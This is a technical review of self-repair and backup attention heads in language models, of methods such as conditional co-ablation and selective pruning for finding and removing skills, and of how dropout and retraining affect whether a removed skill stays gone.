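When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the model recovered 0.97 logits through self-repair. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this, the other heads and MLP layers 0.51, and normalization about 0.14. The 0.51 is a net sum that includes anti-erasure neurons as well as backup heads, so real substitutes probably did at most about half of the repair. When twenty or more heads were ablated, the other heads and MLP layers contributed at least twice as much as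 weaker copy suppression. By the end of the series, the ablations had removed more direct contribution than the correct name's entire lead, but the model still scored the correct name higher on average.

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the responding heads caused the repair by holding them at their normal output while the retrieval heads were ablated. In Pythia-1.4B, the correct name's lead grew by 0.03 logits after the ablation alone, but fell by 0.35 when the selected backup heads were also held fixed. As a control, they did the same to heads that had hardly responded. Holding heads fixed gives stronger evidence than a rise in a head's direct effect, because it measures what the output would have been without those heads' response.

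Another experiment tested whether the backup heads activate because they detect a gap in the retrieval heads' output. In the Pythia models, the backup heads responded when that output was removed for the whole model, but hardly at all when it was removed only from their own input. The copy-suppression heads did respond to this narrower removal. Backup heads therefore seem to react to wider changes in the model, perhaps passed on by other components.

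### Less repair in larger models

Rushing and Nanda's largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they didn't compare models at equal damage. Gupta and colleagues made that comparison for six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. They adjusted the ablation so that each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then tested each one on 2,000 new sentences. The share repaired in the table is the removed contribution minus the fall in the lead, as a percentage of the removed contribution. For the last column, they held both the backup heads and the copy-suppression heads at their normal output.

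| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in the lead | Share repaired | Fall with both responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 1.02 |

The three smaller models repaired slightly more than the full loss, and the larger ones repaired between a third and a half of it. Blocking both responses removed all or nearly all of the repair in every model except the 1.4B one, where it removed about two thirds. Among the small models, weaker copy suppression supplied most of the repair at 410M but none at 1B, where a single backup head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response among the attention heads.

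Copy suppression can make up for a loss only as far as it was already active, and the larger models had less of it. It reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong name by about 25% at 410M and about 5% at 12B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of small models favour the correct name too strongly, and that suppression then corrects this overshoot. In the four smaller models, the lead rose above its final value partway through the layers and then fell, and the overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training. However, the overshoot disappears if one measures the correct name's lead over the average of all other tokens, so it may be specific to the comparison with the wrong name.

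The decline in backup is harder to explain. At 12B, holding fixed the 34 heads that made up the main positive response increased the damage by 0.30 logits, yet the changes in all remaining heads added up to only 0.07 logits. Other heads may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled much of the benefit, a possibility Gupta and colleagues leave for later work.

Less self-repair doesn't mean that a skill is easier to remove from a larger model. The 1B model had 27 heads that met the criterion for a retrieval head, and the 12B model had 389. The larger model may depend less on repair because it already spreads the work over more heads, and a pruner would then have to find more of them. The evidence for the trend is also limited to one task and one training run per model size. OPT, a model family from Meta, showed a similar decline in repair when Gupta and colleagues reduced the precision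 of the retrieval heads' weights. However, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes GPT-2 medium and large as extreme cases of compensation after the ablation of induction heads, which continue repeated text.

### Why repair appears without dropout

McGrath and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout caused the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The idea is sound in theory. Suppose the correct output is 1, the dropout rate is 0.1, and a later unit can detect whether the main unit is present. With the best weights, the expected squared error is 0.1 if one unit supplies the output, 0.05 if two units share it, and 0.01 if the second unit supplies it only when the first is missing. Dropout would therefore favor a backup even more than two units sharing the output equally.

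McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout on units or layers. Their result shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though they concluded that they had disproved the dropout hypothesis. With only one model, they couldn't test whether dropout strengthens self-repair where developers use it. That would require training the same language model with and without dropout and ablating components in both.

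McGrath and colleagues found self-repair puzzling, because it protects against damage that never happens in normal use and so seems to waste parameters. They conjectured, without offering evidence, that training might sometimes break a component by accident, which would reward robustness much as dropout does. They called this natural dropout.

Rushing and Nanda favour a different explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. If a layer is removed, the layers after it have more error to reduce, so they make up part of the loss. Suppose, for example, that an output starts at 0, the target is 1, and each of four layers closes half of the remaining gap. They add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, for a total of 0.9375. With any one layer removed, the other three reach 0.875.

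| Layer removed | Its direct effect | Fall in the output | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| Third | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Fourth | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |

Every layer in this example lowers the error of the intact network, so none is a backup, and training can produce this arrangement without noise. The layers' direct effects differ by a factor of eight, yet removing any one of them does the same damage. The two measures were also only weakly related in the Chinchilla model. Later layers respond in proportion to how much is lost, as did most of the units that Ahmad and colleagues followed.

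Some experiments support the hypothesis. Rushing and Nanda fed the output of certain heads back into their own input and found that the heads then wrote less, as if the work were already done. One head in GPT-2 medium wrote less the more of its output they fed back. They also found that backup name movers copy names in ordinary text without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads copied the name in the indirect-object task as well. This suggests that both kinds of head respond to the same signal and that the earlier ones usually respond first.

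Other observations count against iterative inference as an explanation. Some heads write more when they receive their own output. Rushing and Nanda also have the impression that induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token aren't repaired at all. Gupta and colleagues hid the retrieval heads from the backup heads, and the result rules out the simplest version, in which a later head writes little because it reads the earlier head's output directly. Iterative inference is probably part of the explanation for tasks that several heads can do, such as copying a name, and a poor explanation for tasks that require a fixed sequence of different steps.

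### Backup or by-product

Repair might also be an artefact of ablation, which can put a model in states that no input would produce. Ahmad and colleagues measured how often this happens when they replace a name mover head's output with its mean. In GPT-2 small, the mean fell outside the range between the head's values for the two versions of the sentence in 40% of cases for one of the two main name movers and 8% for the other. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalization scale fixed, to reduce such side effects.

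Self-repair also occurs when heads are damaged but not removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads kept working, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the correct name's lead fell by only 0.54.

Models can also recover from damage to their input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only models on clean number sequences. The models often continued a sequence correctly after some of its numbers were corrupted, and ablating half or all of the eight heads in one layer barely affected this recovery on average. Garg and Beck distinguish this from repair after ablation, but it shows that a network can tolerate disturbed internal states without training on disturbed data.

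None of these studies shows that training selected for backup units because they protect against lost parts. The backup name movers do other work in the intact model, erasure already shapes that model's output, and normalization serves another purpose. Ahmad and colleagues found the same compensating units in the versions of their four models without instruction tuning, so the behaviour comes from pretraining. Most self-repair is therefore probably a by-product of how these models compute their answers. It can still cause problems for someone pruning a model, because the skill survives if a later head copies the missing name, whatever the reason the head was there.

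Pruning can also remove the components that would repair the loss. Gupta and colleagues pruned half of the eligible attention heads in each Pythia model. When they chose the heads at random, net repair varied around zero, probably because many of the heads that would have compensated were gone too. When they chose sets that included as many of the ten strongest retrieval heads as possible, the models still repaired part of the loss, so deleting a skill would require finding the backup heads first. The share repaired fell as model size increased.

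## Backup units that single-unit tests miss

Deleting a skill that later heads can restore requires finding those heads first. Ablating units one at a time is a poor way to find them, because the compensation that Rushing and Nanda measured appears only after another unit is removed.

### Two units that can each do the job

Suppose a network's output is 1 if unit A or unit B is present, and 0 if both are missing. Call the fall in output after a removal its effect, $E$. Removing A alone has an effect of 0, and so does removing B alone, but removing both has an effect of 1. Once A is gone, B's effect has therefore risen from 0 to 1, although B itself hasn't changed. This rise is the interaction between the two units:

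$$J(A,B) = \underbrace{E(A,B) - E(A)}_{\text{B's effect once A is gone}} - \;E(B)$$

| Arrangement | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of both | B's effect once A is gone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each unit supplies half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The function needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| A writes 1, B cancels 60% of it | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

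Adding up the single effects gives the right total only when each unit supplies half. The last row shows that a positive interaction doesn't prove that B is a backup, since B may instead have stopped doing harm.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) reports both positive and negative interactions in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing the indirect object. One head in layer 10 behaves like a backup, with an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 when the name movers are removed. The S-inhibition heads depend on earlier heads for information about the position of the subject's name, and every one of the 36 pairings between the two groups has a negative interaction. Removing a particular S-inhibition head cuts the harm done by the two negative name movers by about half, which is a positive interaction even though no head has taken over another's work.

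If a backup is silent, no measurement of that unit alone in the intact network can reveal it. Let $q$ be 1 while the main unit is present and 0 once it is gone, let $b$ be the backup's activity, and let the output be $q + (1-q)\,b$. In the intact network $b$ is multiplied by 0, so removing the backup changes nothing. The gradient of the output with respect to $b$, which many faster importance scores rely on, is also 0. A unit that never affects the output would give the same results.

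### Removing pairs of neurons

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested pairs of neurons in a network small enough to make this easy. The network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and classified MNIST digits with 94.6% accuracy. They removed neurons from the first hidden layer by setting their incoming weights to zero. Removing a single neuron lowered accuracy by between almost zero and 44.5 percentage points.

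Removing two neurons together could do more damage than the combined damage from removing each one alone. This extra damage was largest for neurons 4 and 16. For one pair, the network misread more than half of the 6s only when both neurons were missing. Meyes and colleagues conclude that some features are stored redundantly, in more than one neuron.

This redundancy can't be self-repair, because neurons in the same layer don't receive each other's output and so can't respond to each other's loss. It also may not involve two copies of a feature. Suppose the score for "6" leads the next-highest score by 3, and two neurons that detect different parts of the digit each add 2 to that lead. Removing either neuron leaves a lead of 1, so the answer is still right. Removing both puts "6" behind by 1, so the answer is wrong. The two neurons therefore interact in their effect on accuracy, but not in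 their effect on the lead, which falls by 2 for each neuron removed.

Removing two neurons together could also improve accuracy by more than the sum of the gains from removing each alone. Removing neurons 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 points, compared with 3.14 and 0.45 points for the single removals. Losing a backup wouldn't explain this extra gain. The experiment shows that single removals can mislead, but it is weaker evidence about why, and Meyes and colleagues describe only a few of the layer's 190 possible pairs.

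They also found four neurons that had little effect when removed alone and whose incoming weights had barely changed from their random starting values. These neurons were probably unused. A neuron with a small effect but incoming weights that changed a lot during training would be a better candidate for a backup, though only a joint removal could confirm it.

### Ranking units by how much their effect grows

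Conditional co-ablation, a method from July 2026, applies the two-unit calculation to whole sets. It starts from a known set of main units, $S$, and scores every other unit $u$ by removing it twice, first from the intact model and then from a model that has already lost all of $S$. The score is the growth in the unit's effect:

$$\text{score}(u) = V(z_S - z_{S,u}) - V(z - z_u), \qquad V(d) = \sum_t p_t\,(d_t - \bar d)^2$$

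$z$ is the list of logits for all tokens, and its subscripts show what is missing. $V$ measures the size of a change $d$ in the logits, $p_t$ is the probability that the intact model gives token $t$, and $\bar d$ is the average change weighted by these probabilities. Changes to likely tokens affect $V$ more, and a change that shifts every logit equally adds nothing to $V$ because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The score is an average over many prompts.

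Because $V$ squares the changes, the score compares their size and ignores their direction. A unit that cancels part of the main signal has a large effect in the intact model and a small one after the main unit is removed, so its score is negative. This helps keep such units out of the list of backups. A simpler ranking, based on how much each head's direct contribution to the correct name grows, repeatedly put a negative name mover in the top eight.

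One test of conditional co-ablation used GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, where Wang and colleagues had identified three main name-mover heads and eight backups. In the intact model, the correct name leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Zeroing the three main heads lowers the lead by 0.28, and zeroing the eight backups lowers it by 0.30. Zeroing all eleven lowers it by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 total from zeroing each head separately.

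Together, the backups already contributed 0.57 logits to the lead in the intact model, and this rose to 1.68 after the name movers were removed. When the developers reduced the name movers' output in four equal steps, the backups' effect grew by nearly the same amount each time, with no sign of a threshold. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39.

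### How well it finds the known backups

ROC-AUC measures the quality of the ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best attribution score computed on the intact model, which estimates each head's importance to the answer, reached 0.815. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed gave 0.758, because heads that were already important also ranked high. Most of the gain therefore comes from subtracting each head's effect in the intact model.

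The ranking would be less useful for pruning than its ROC-AUC of 0.941 suggests. On average, about eight of the 133 heads not known to be backups rank above a known backup. The top eight heads included only four of the eight known backups, and the top twenty included about six.

Several controls tested whether the method finds backups for the heads in $S$ or any heads that react to damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the developers chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change to the output. With these sets as $S$, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.40 on average. With the real name movers, it was still 0.91 when the candidates were restricted to the last three layers, which contain all eight backups. Holding the normalization scales at their intact values raised it to 0.98, so the rescaling that contributes to self-repair doesn't explain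 why the backups stand out.

The labels are a weaker point because Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers, so a method that does the same should agree with their labels. The developers therefore made a second list, containing five heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. The ROC-AUC for this list was 0.98.

Another method gives nearly the same ranking with less computation. Heads whose output grows and shrinks with that of the name movers from prompt to prompt are likely to be backups, and ranking heads by this correlation scored 0.93 without removing any. The argument about silent backups still holds, since the correlation compares two units and real backups aren't silent. However, the correlation picked out a different group of heads. The developers removed each method's top eight along with the name movers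 and compared the resulting lead with the lead after removing the known backups. The average difference was 0.99 logits for conditional co-ablation and 1.79 for the correlation. Random heads gave 1.24, so even conditional co-ablation matched the known backups only loosely.

### Completing a circuit

A list of the heads responsible for a task is incomplete if it leaves out the backups. To measure incompleteness, researchers kept only the listed heads active, replaced the output of every other head with its mean, and recorded how much removing the name movers reduced the correct name's lead. Incompleteness is the difference between this reduction and the one in the full model. For example, if the lead falls by 0.3 logits in the full model and 1.05 in the reduced one, incompleteness is 0.75.

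Adding the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit without backups lowered incompleteness from 0.75 to 0.21. Another version of the same work gives a drop from 0.47 to 0.24, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. In that version, adding eight random heads made no improvement. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a known backup. A circuit can therefore reproduce the full model's response without containing the right heads.

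No other model has a documented list of backups, so the tests on eight further models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, instead measured damage to their ability to continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. The developers removed each model's four strongest induction heads, then ten more selected by conditional co-ablation. This did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing the same four plus ten random heads.

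Removing random heads is a weak baseline for a task that depends on a few specialized heads. Removing the ten next-strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the selected ones in three of the eight models. Removing the ten heads with the largest single-removal effects also did more damage in three models. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the factor was 22, a gradient-based score from the intact model did equally well. These results show that the selected heads matter for the task, but they provide little evidence that finding them requires removing the main heads first.

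A more direct test removed the main heads, then held one remaining head at a time at its normal output to measure how much of the repair that head supplied. The growth in a head's effect correlated positively with its share of the repair in 11 of 12 cases, covering four types of main head in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### When there is more than one backup

Conditional co-ablation can't find the main units itself, so it needs a list of them. A partial list may be enough, because listing one of the three name movers gave almost the same ROC-AUC as listing all three. Wrong entries do more harm than missing ones. Adding four unrelated heads lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74.

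With a known set, the method needs only about two runs per candidate, which took six minutes on a single graphics processor for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Without a known set, a researcher would have to test combinations. At the same speed, testing all 523,776 pairs of heads would take about a day, and testing all triples would take about a year. Testing combinations of neurons would take far longer, since a single layer of Llama-7B has 60 million pairs.

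Removing one unit and then testing the others individually can still miss backups. Suppose A, B and C can each supply a function alone. Once A is gone, removing either B or C alone has no effect because the other can still supply the function. Both score 0, like an irrelevant unit, and B's effect appears only after A and C are both gone. Conditional co-ablation works in GPT-2 small because each backup supplies only part of what is missing, so each removal has some effect. Measuring logits rather than accuracy also helps. If ten copies each add a tenth of the correct answer's logit lead, every removal lowers the lead, but accuracy may not change until the ninth or tenth.

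*Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured how the effects of removing three groups in GPT-2 small combine, namely the name movers, the backups and the negative name movers. The interaction between name movers and negative name movers was larger than the one between name movers and backups, which the paper attributes to copy suppression. Single groups and pairs of groups didn't account for the whole effect, leaving a three-way interaction of 0.32 logits with mean ablation and 0.60 with zero ablation.

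One remedy is to add the newly found heads to $S$ and scan again, reusing the measurements from the intact model. GPT-2 small would need at least one more round. With all three name movers and all eight known backups removed, the correct name still leads by about 1.27 logits, half its original lead, and the model gets 71% of the sentences right.

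## Removing a skill by pruning, and whether dropout makes it harder

Programming is a much broader skill than choosing the right name to complete a sentence, and nobody has a list of the units it depends on. Pruning such a skill requires a quick way to rank hundreds of thousands of units, and the ranking has to account for backup units. In the main comparison of pruning in language models with and without dropout, the models trained with dropout were easier to prune, although dropout should make pruning harder if it spreads functions over more units.

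### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, developed a method called selective pruning, which needs two sets of text. The forget set contains examples of the unwanted skill, and the retain set contains examples of what the model should still be able to do. The method runs the model on both sets and records how active each neuron is. The usual measure of importance is the average size of the neuron's activation $z$, ignoring its sign:

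$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z(d)|, \qquad \text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on general text scores about 6. The method sets the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. Dividing by the retain score protects neurons that do a lot of other work, which is the second condition for clean removal. But the score measures a neuron's activity rather than its effect, so a neuron that averages 0.06 and 0.01 also scores about 6, even if the model hardly uses it.

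Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the neurons at a time and recalculated all the scores after each step, because McGrath and colleagues had found that backups appear when part of a model is removed. Suppose a backup neuron's activity averages 0.1 on both sets, giving it a score of 1. If its activity on code rises to 0.5 after the main neuron is removed, its score rises to 5 and the next step may remove it. Rescoring can therefore find some of the backups that conditional co-ablation would find, without testing units individually, but only those whose own activity changes.

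Rescoring made little difference in the early steps. In OPT-1.3B, a single ranking made on the intact model did slightly better than rescoring there, by a margin close to the statistical error. The single ranking became unreliable only after heavy pruning, when code accuracy sometimes rose as more neurons were removed. Either backups matter little in the early steps, or average activity is too crude a measure to find them.

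### How cleanly code comes out

The main test was to remove a model's programming ability while keeping its ability on general text. Pochinkov and Schoots used code from GitHub as the forget set. For the retain set, they filtered most of the code out of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They pruned neurons in the MLP layers and measured accuracy as the share of tokens the model predicted correctly.

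The largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, had lost about 35% of its accuracy on code when it had lost 5% of its accuracy on general text, and about 80% when it had lost 20%. These losses are relative to the model's starting accuracy. For example, OPT-1.3B starts at 70% on code and 51% on general text, so losses of 80% and 20% would leave it at about 14% and 41%. The pruning is very selective for such a simple score, but a model that has lost a fifth of its general accuracy is badly damaged.

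How well pruning separated two skills depended on how much they had in common. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, while a vision model's ability to recognise birds was easy to separate from its ability to recognise other classes. Single classes were even easier to separate. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, pruning reduced accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, but accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%.

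Removing whole attention heads was much less selective than removing single neurons, whether those neurons were in the MLP layers or inside the heads. This agrees with Li and Subramani's finding that large units tend to serve every task.

Selective pruning has worked less well in some newer models. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, used it as a baseline on one Gemma and three Llama models, with school mathematics and Python as the two skills. It removed mathematics and kept Python. When they tried to remove Python and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense even with only 0.01% of the neurons pruned, or about 35 neurons in a model the size of Llama-2-7B.

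Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to neurons that the two skills share. In a Gemma model, they found that some neurons that respond strongly to programming keywords also respond to numbers. But sharing alone doesn't easily explain how losing so few neurons could ruin the whole output. Pochinkov and Schoots had seen a similar collapse in Llama 2, where accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell to zero after two small pruning steps. They suspected they had deleted a few critical neurons with very large activations, which affect the normalization of the whole residual stream. If so, the failure reflects a weakness of the score, and a method that spares those neurons might still separate Python from mathematics.

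### The surprise about dropout

Separability is how much of one skill pruning can remove before other skills suffer. Pochinkov and Schoots measured it as the largest gap, at any pruning step, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text. The table gives this gap in percentage points for models of roughly similar size, along with the differences Pochinkov and Schoots list between the models. GeLU is a smoother version of ReLU. An attention neuron is one component of the signal inside an attention head, just before the head writes to the residual stream.

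| Model | Dropout rate | Activation function | Biases | Gap, MLP neurons | Gap, attention neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | ReLU | Yes | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 0.1 | GeLU | No | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 0.1 | GeLU | Yes | 58.3 | 41.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | None | GeLU | Yes | 46.2 | 46.6 |

When Pochinkov and Schoots pruned MLP neurons, skills were hardest to separate in Pythia, the only family trained without dropout. This surprised them, because they had expected dropout to create redundancy and so make skills harder to separate. In OPT and Galactica, which used dropout in their MLP layers, pruning MLP neurons was clearly more selective than pruning attention neurons. In Pythia, the two were almost equally selective. (They write that MLP neurons had a marginal advantage in Pythia, but in their figures attention neurons are ahead by 0.4 points.) They inferred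 that dropout makes neurons more specific to a task, and pointed to the toy models in which dropout reduces superposition.

Neither the activation function nor the presence of biases can explain the result alone. Galactica and RoBERTa use the same activation function as Pythia, and OPT and RoBERTa have biases, as Pythia does, yet all three are more separable than Pythia. OPT's ReLU could still explain part of its high score, since the method treats zero as a neuron's resting value and a ReLU neuron often outputs exactly zero.

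The training data is a more serious problem. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which is about 10% code and is also the source of the retain set. OPT and Galactica were trained on other mixtures, and Galactica was built for scientific text. The amount of code in the training data, and the other text it is mixed with, could easily affect how many neurons a model uses for both code and prose. Pythia also runs its attention and MLP layers in parallel, while in OPT the MLP layer's input includes the output of the preceding attention layer. Pythia is the only family trained without dropout, so any of its other distinctive features could explain the result equally well.

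The differences are also modest. The MLP gap varies by 7.2 points among the three models that share a dropout rate, and Galactica is only 6.2 points above Pythia. Pythia had the most separable attention neurons of the four models. On another measure, which ignores the 50 most common tokens and accepts the right token anywhere in the model's top ten, the MLP gap after 20 steps was 38.7 for Pythia and 65.6 for both OPT and Galactica. That would be a much larger difference, but OPT and Galactica also have identical scores for attention heads, so there may be a copying error.

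RoBERTa weakens the comparison between attention and MLP layers within models. It is a variant of BERT, which normally uses dropout in both kinds of layer. Yet RoBERTa's MLP neurons were 17 points more separable than its attention neurons, a wider margin than in Galactica. Dropout can't explain that difference if both kinds of layer had it.

### Where in the layer dropout acts

Dropout may not have acted on the pruned neurons at all. Pochinkov and Schoots removed neurons in the middle of the MLP layer, but the original transformer and many later models applied dropout to the output of each attention and MLP layer, just before it joins the residual stream. Pochinkov and Schoots don't specify where in the layer each of their models used dropout.

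The position matters for the variance penalty. Let $c_{jk}$ be what neuron $j$ contributes to dimension $k$ of the layer's output. If dropout acts on the output, each mask multiplies a sum over all the neurons:

$$\tilde f_k = \frac{m_k}{r}\sum_j c_{jk}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \frac{1-r}{r}\sum_k\Big(\sum_j c_{jk}\Big)^2$$

When dropout acts on the output, the penalty depends only on the total in each dimension. At a dropout rate of 0.1, it is 0.11 whether one neuron contributes 1 to a dimension or four neurons contribute 0.25 each. If dropout acted on the neurons, the penalties would be 0.11 and 0.03, which favours spreading the contribution across neurons. Dropout on the output means a function has to be spread over several dimensions of the residual stream, but a single neuron can do that alone because it writes to all of them.

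This would remove the conflict between the theory and the pruning results, since dropout in that position doesn't directly push the network to make MLP neurons redundant. It resembles the shift that Zhou and colleagues saw in AlexNet, from the layer with dropout to the layer before it. However, this explanation covers only why neurons in models trained with dropout need not be less specialized than Pythia's, not why they should be more specialized.

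### The same model with and without dropout

Liu and colleagues, whose case against dropout in pretraining appeared earlier, tested the related question of whether dropout makes it harder to change a fact that a model has learned. They edited facts in BERT models that they had trained with a dropout rate of 0.1 or with none. The models had the same architecture and training text, which avoids the problems of comparing OPT with Pythia.

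Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, "capital" and Paris, and the data set phrases each relation in many ways. Liu and colleagues swapped objects among facts with the same relation, so the model might have to give "Rome" as the capital of France. They used two editing methods and tested the edits on phrasings not used for editing.

MEND changes the weights. It begins with the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would use, and a small additional network converts it into a more targeted weight change. Training this network minimizes

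$$L = c_{\text{edit}}\,L_{\text{edit}} + L_{\text{loc}}$$

where $L_{\text{edit}}$ is low if the edited model gives the new object, $L_{\text{loc}}$ is low if its predictions about unrelated facts stay the same, and $c_{\text{edit}}$ sets the balance between them.

ReFT leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal representation $h$ while it processes a sentence:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

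The rows of $R$ are a few perpendicular directions, four in this experiment. The change replaces $Rh$, what the representation contains along those directions, with the learned quantity $Wh+b$ and leaves everything along other directions as it was. Liu and colleagues applied it in four of BERT's layers, at the first and last token of each sentence.

After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded more often in the models trained without dropout. The difference was statistically clear across five training runs, though Liu and colleagues describe these models as only slightly more editable. ReFT worked equally well with and without dropout.

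Their explanation is that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so changing one copy leaves the others intact. For example, if three copies each add 1 to the score for "Paris" and the edit reverses only one, "Paris" still scores highest. This would also explain the ReFT result if the copies all write to the residual stream and ReFT intervenes after their outputs are summed. Liu and colleagues instead think the ReFT result arises because dropout changes the distances between stored facts, which have less effect on a method that works in perpendicular directions.

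The multiple-copies explanation is still a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't count copies or ablate any units. The models trained without dropout were also better language models, and a better model may simply give MEND cleaner gradients. One could check this by stopping the dropout-free model's training earlier and comparing models with equal loss.

Editing a fact is also a different task from removing a skill. An edit has to make one answer more likely than another, and it can do this by adding something new while the old fact stays in the weights. Pruning can only remove units, and it has to disable a skill for every prompt that uses it. A model could store three copies of the fact that Paris is the capital of France and still have its programming ability in a compact group of neurons. The BERT result is therefore better evidence about what dropout causes, while the comparison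 of OPT, Galactica, RoBERTa and Pythia is closer to the question of pruning a skill. The two results point in opposite directions, but both effects could be real.

### When the skill comes back

So far, removal has meant that the model performs badly at the skill right after pruning. A stricter test is whether the skill remains absent after further training. Pochinkov and Schoots considered measuring this but judged that it would take too much compute for large models.

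Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran such a test on smaller models in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned GPT-2, DistilGPT2 and DistilBERT (the last two are compressed versions of GPT-2 and BERT) to mark the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked all neurons by how differently they respond to place names and to other words, pruned the top half, and retrained each model on the original task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

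| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 more epochs | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 more epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT almost completely lost the ability but recovered nearly all of it in two epochs (passes through the training data). The neurons most responsive to place names had been concentrated in its last layer, and after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Lo and colleagues found that neurons which took up the concept had often responded to something similar before. One neuron first responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, its strongest responses included "Damascus" and "Maltese", and by the eighth, "Bronze" had returned alongside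 the new words. Relearning can thus make neurons more polysemantic, which would make a second attempt at pruning harder.

The DistilGPT2 results give reason to doubt the ranking. Removing the supposed place-name neurons did much less damage than removing the same number at random, so they can't have been the neurons that mattered most for the task. Lo and colleagues don't give a random comparison for DistilBERT, so part of its collapse may come from losing half of its neurons, regardless of which ones.

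It is also unclear how much of the recovery depended on remnants of the skill that survived pruning. The retraining data contained labelled place names, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so a model that had never learned the task might have learned it almost as quickly as the pruned one recovered. To tell whether pruning left part of a skill behind, researchers have to compare the pruned model's recovery with the progress of a model that never had the skill.

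Lost skills also returned easily in later work. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that pruned Qwen models for mathematics and code regained much of their accuracy with fine-tuning. Lightly pruned models generally ended up more accurate than heavily pruned ones, although the smaller code model did better with 10% or 15% pruned than with 5%.

A model can regain a lost skill even when the retraining doesn't involve that skill. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how models that had unlearned certain content tend to recover it when fine-tuned on harmless data. Those models lost the content through further training rather than pruning, and that kind of unlearning may fail for its own reasons. *Erase or Hide* (2025) traces part of the problem to neurons that learn to suppress the unwanted knowledge without removing it. Pruning can't create such neurons because it adds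 nothing to the model. But it can miss backup units, and retraining could strengthen those or draw on the kind of redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found in image models.

None of these studies prunes a skill from models that differ only in dropout rate and then retrains them. Such a trial could use the pretrained models that Liu and colleagues have released, which include Pythia models with identical architecture and different dropout rates. It would prune coding ability from each model, record how much general accuracy falls, and then count the training steps needed to restore coding ability. The two measures might support different conclusions, because dropout could make a skill easy to disable by pruning but also leave many weaker copies from which it quickly returns.

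### Confining a skill in advance

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Gradient Routing* that one reason pruned models relearn a skill so quickly may be that it is too hard to find all the units that carry it in a finished model. They propose deciding where the skill will go before training starts. The whole network processes every text, but when a text involves the unwanted skill, a mask blocks or reduces the learning signal everywhere except in a chosen group of units. After training, the developers delete that group.

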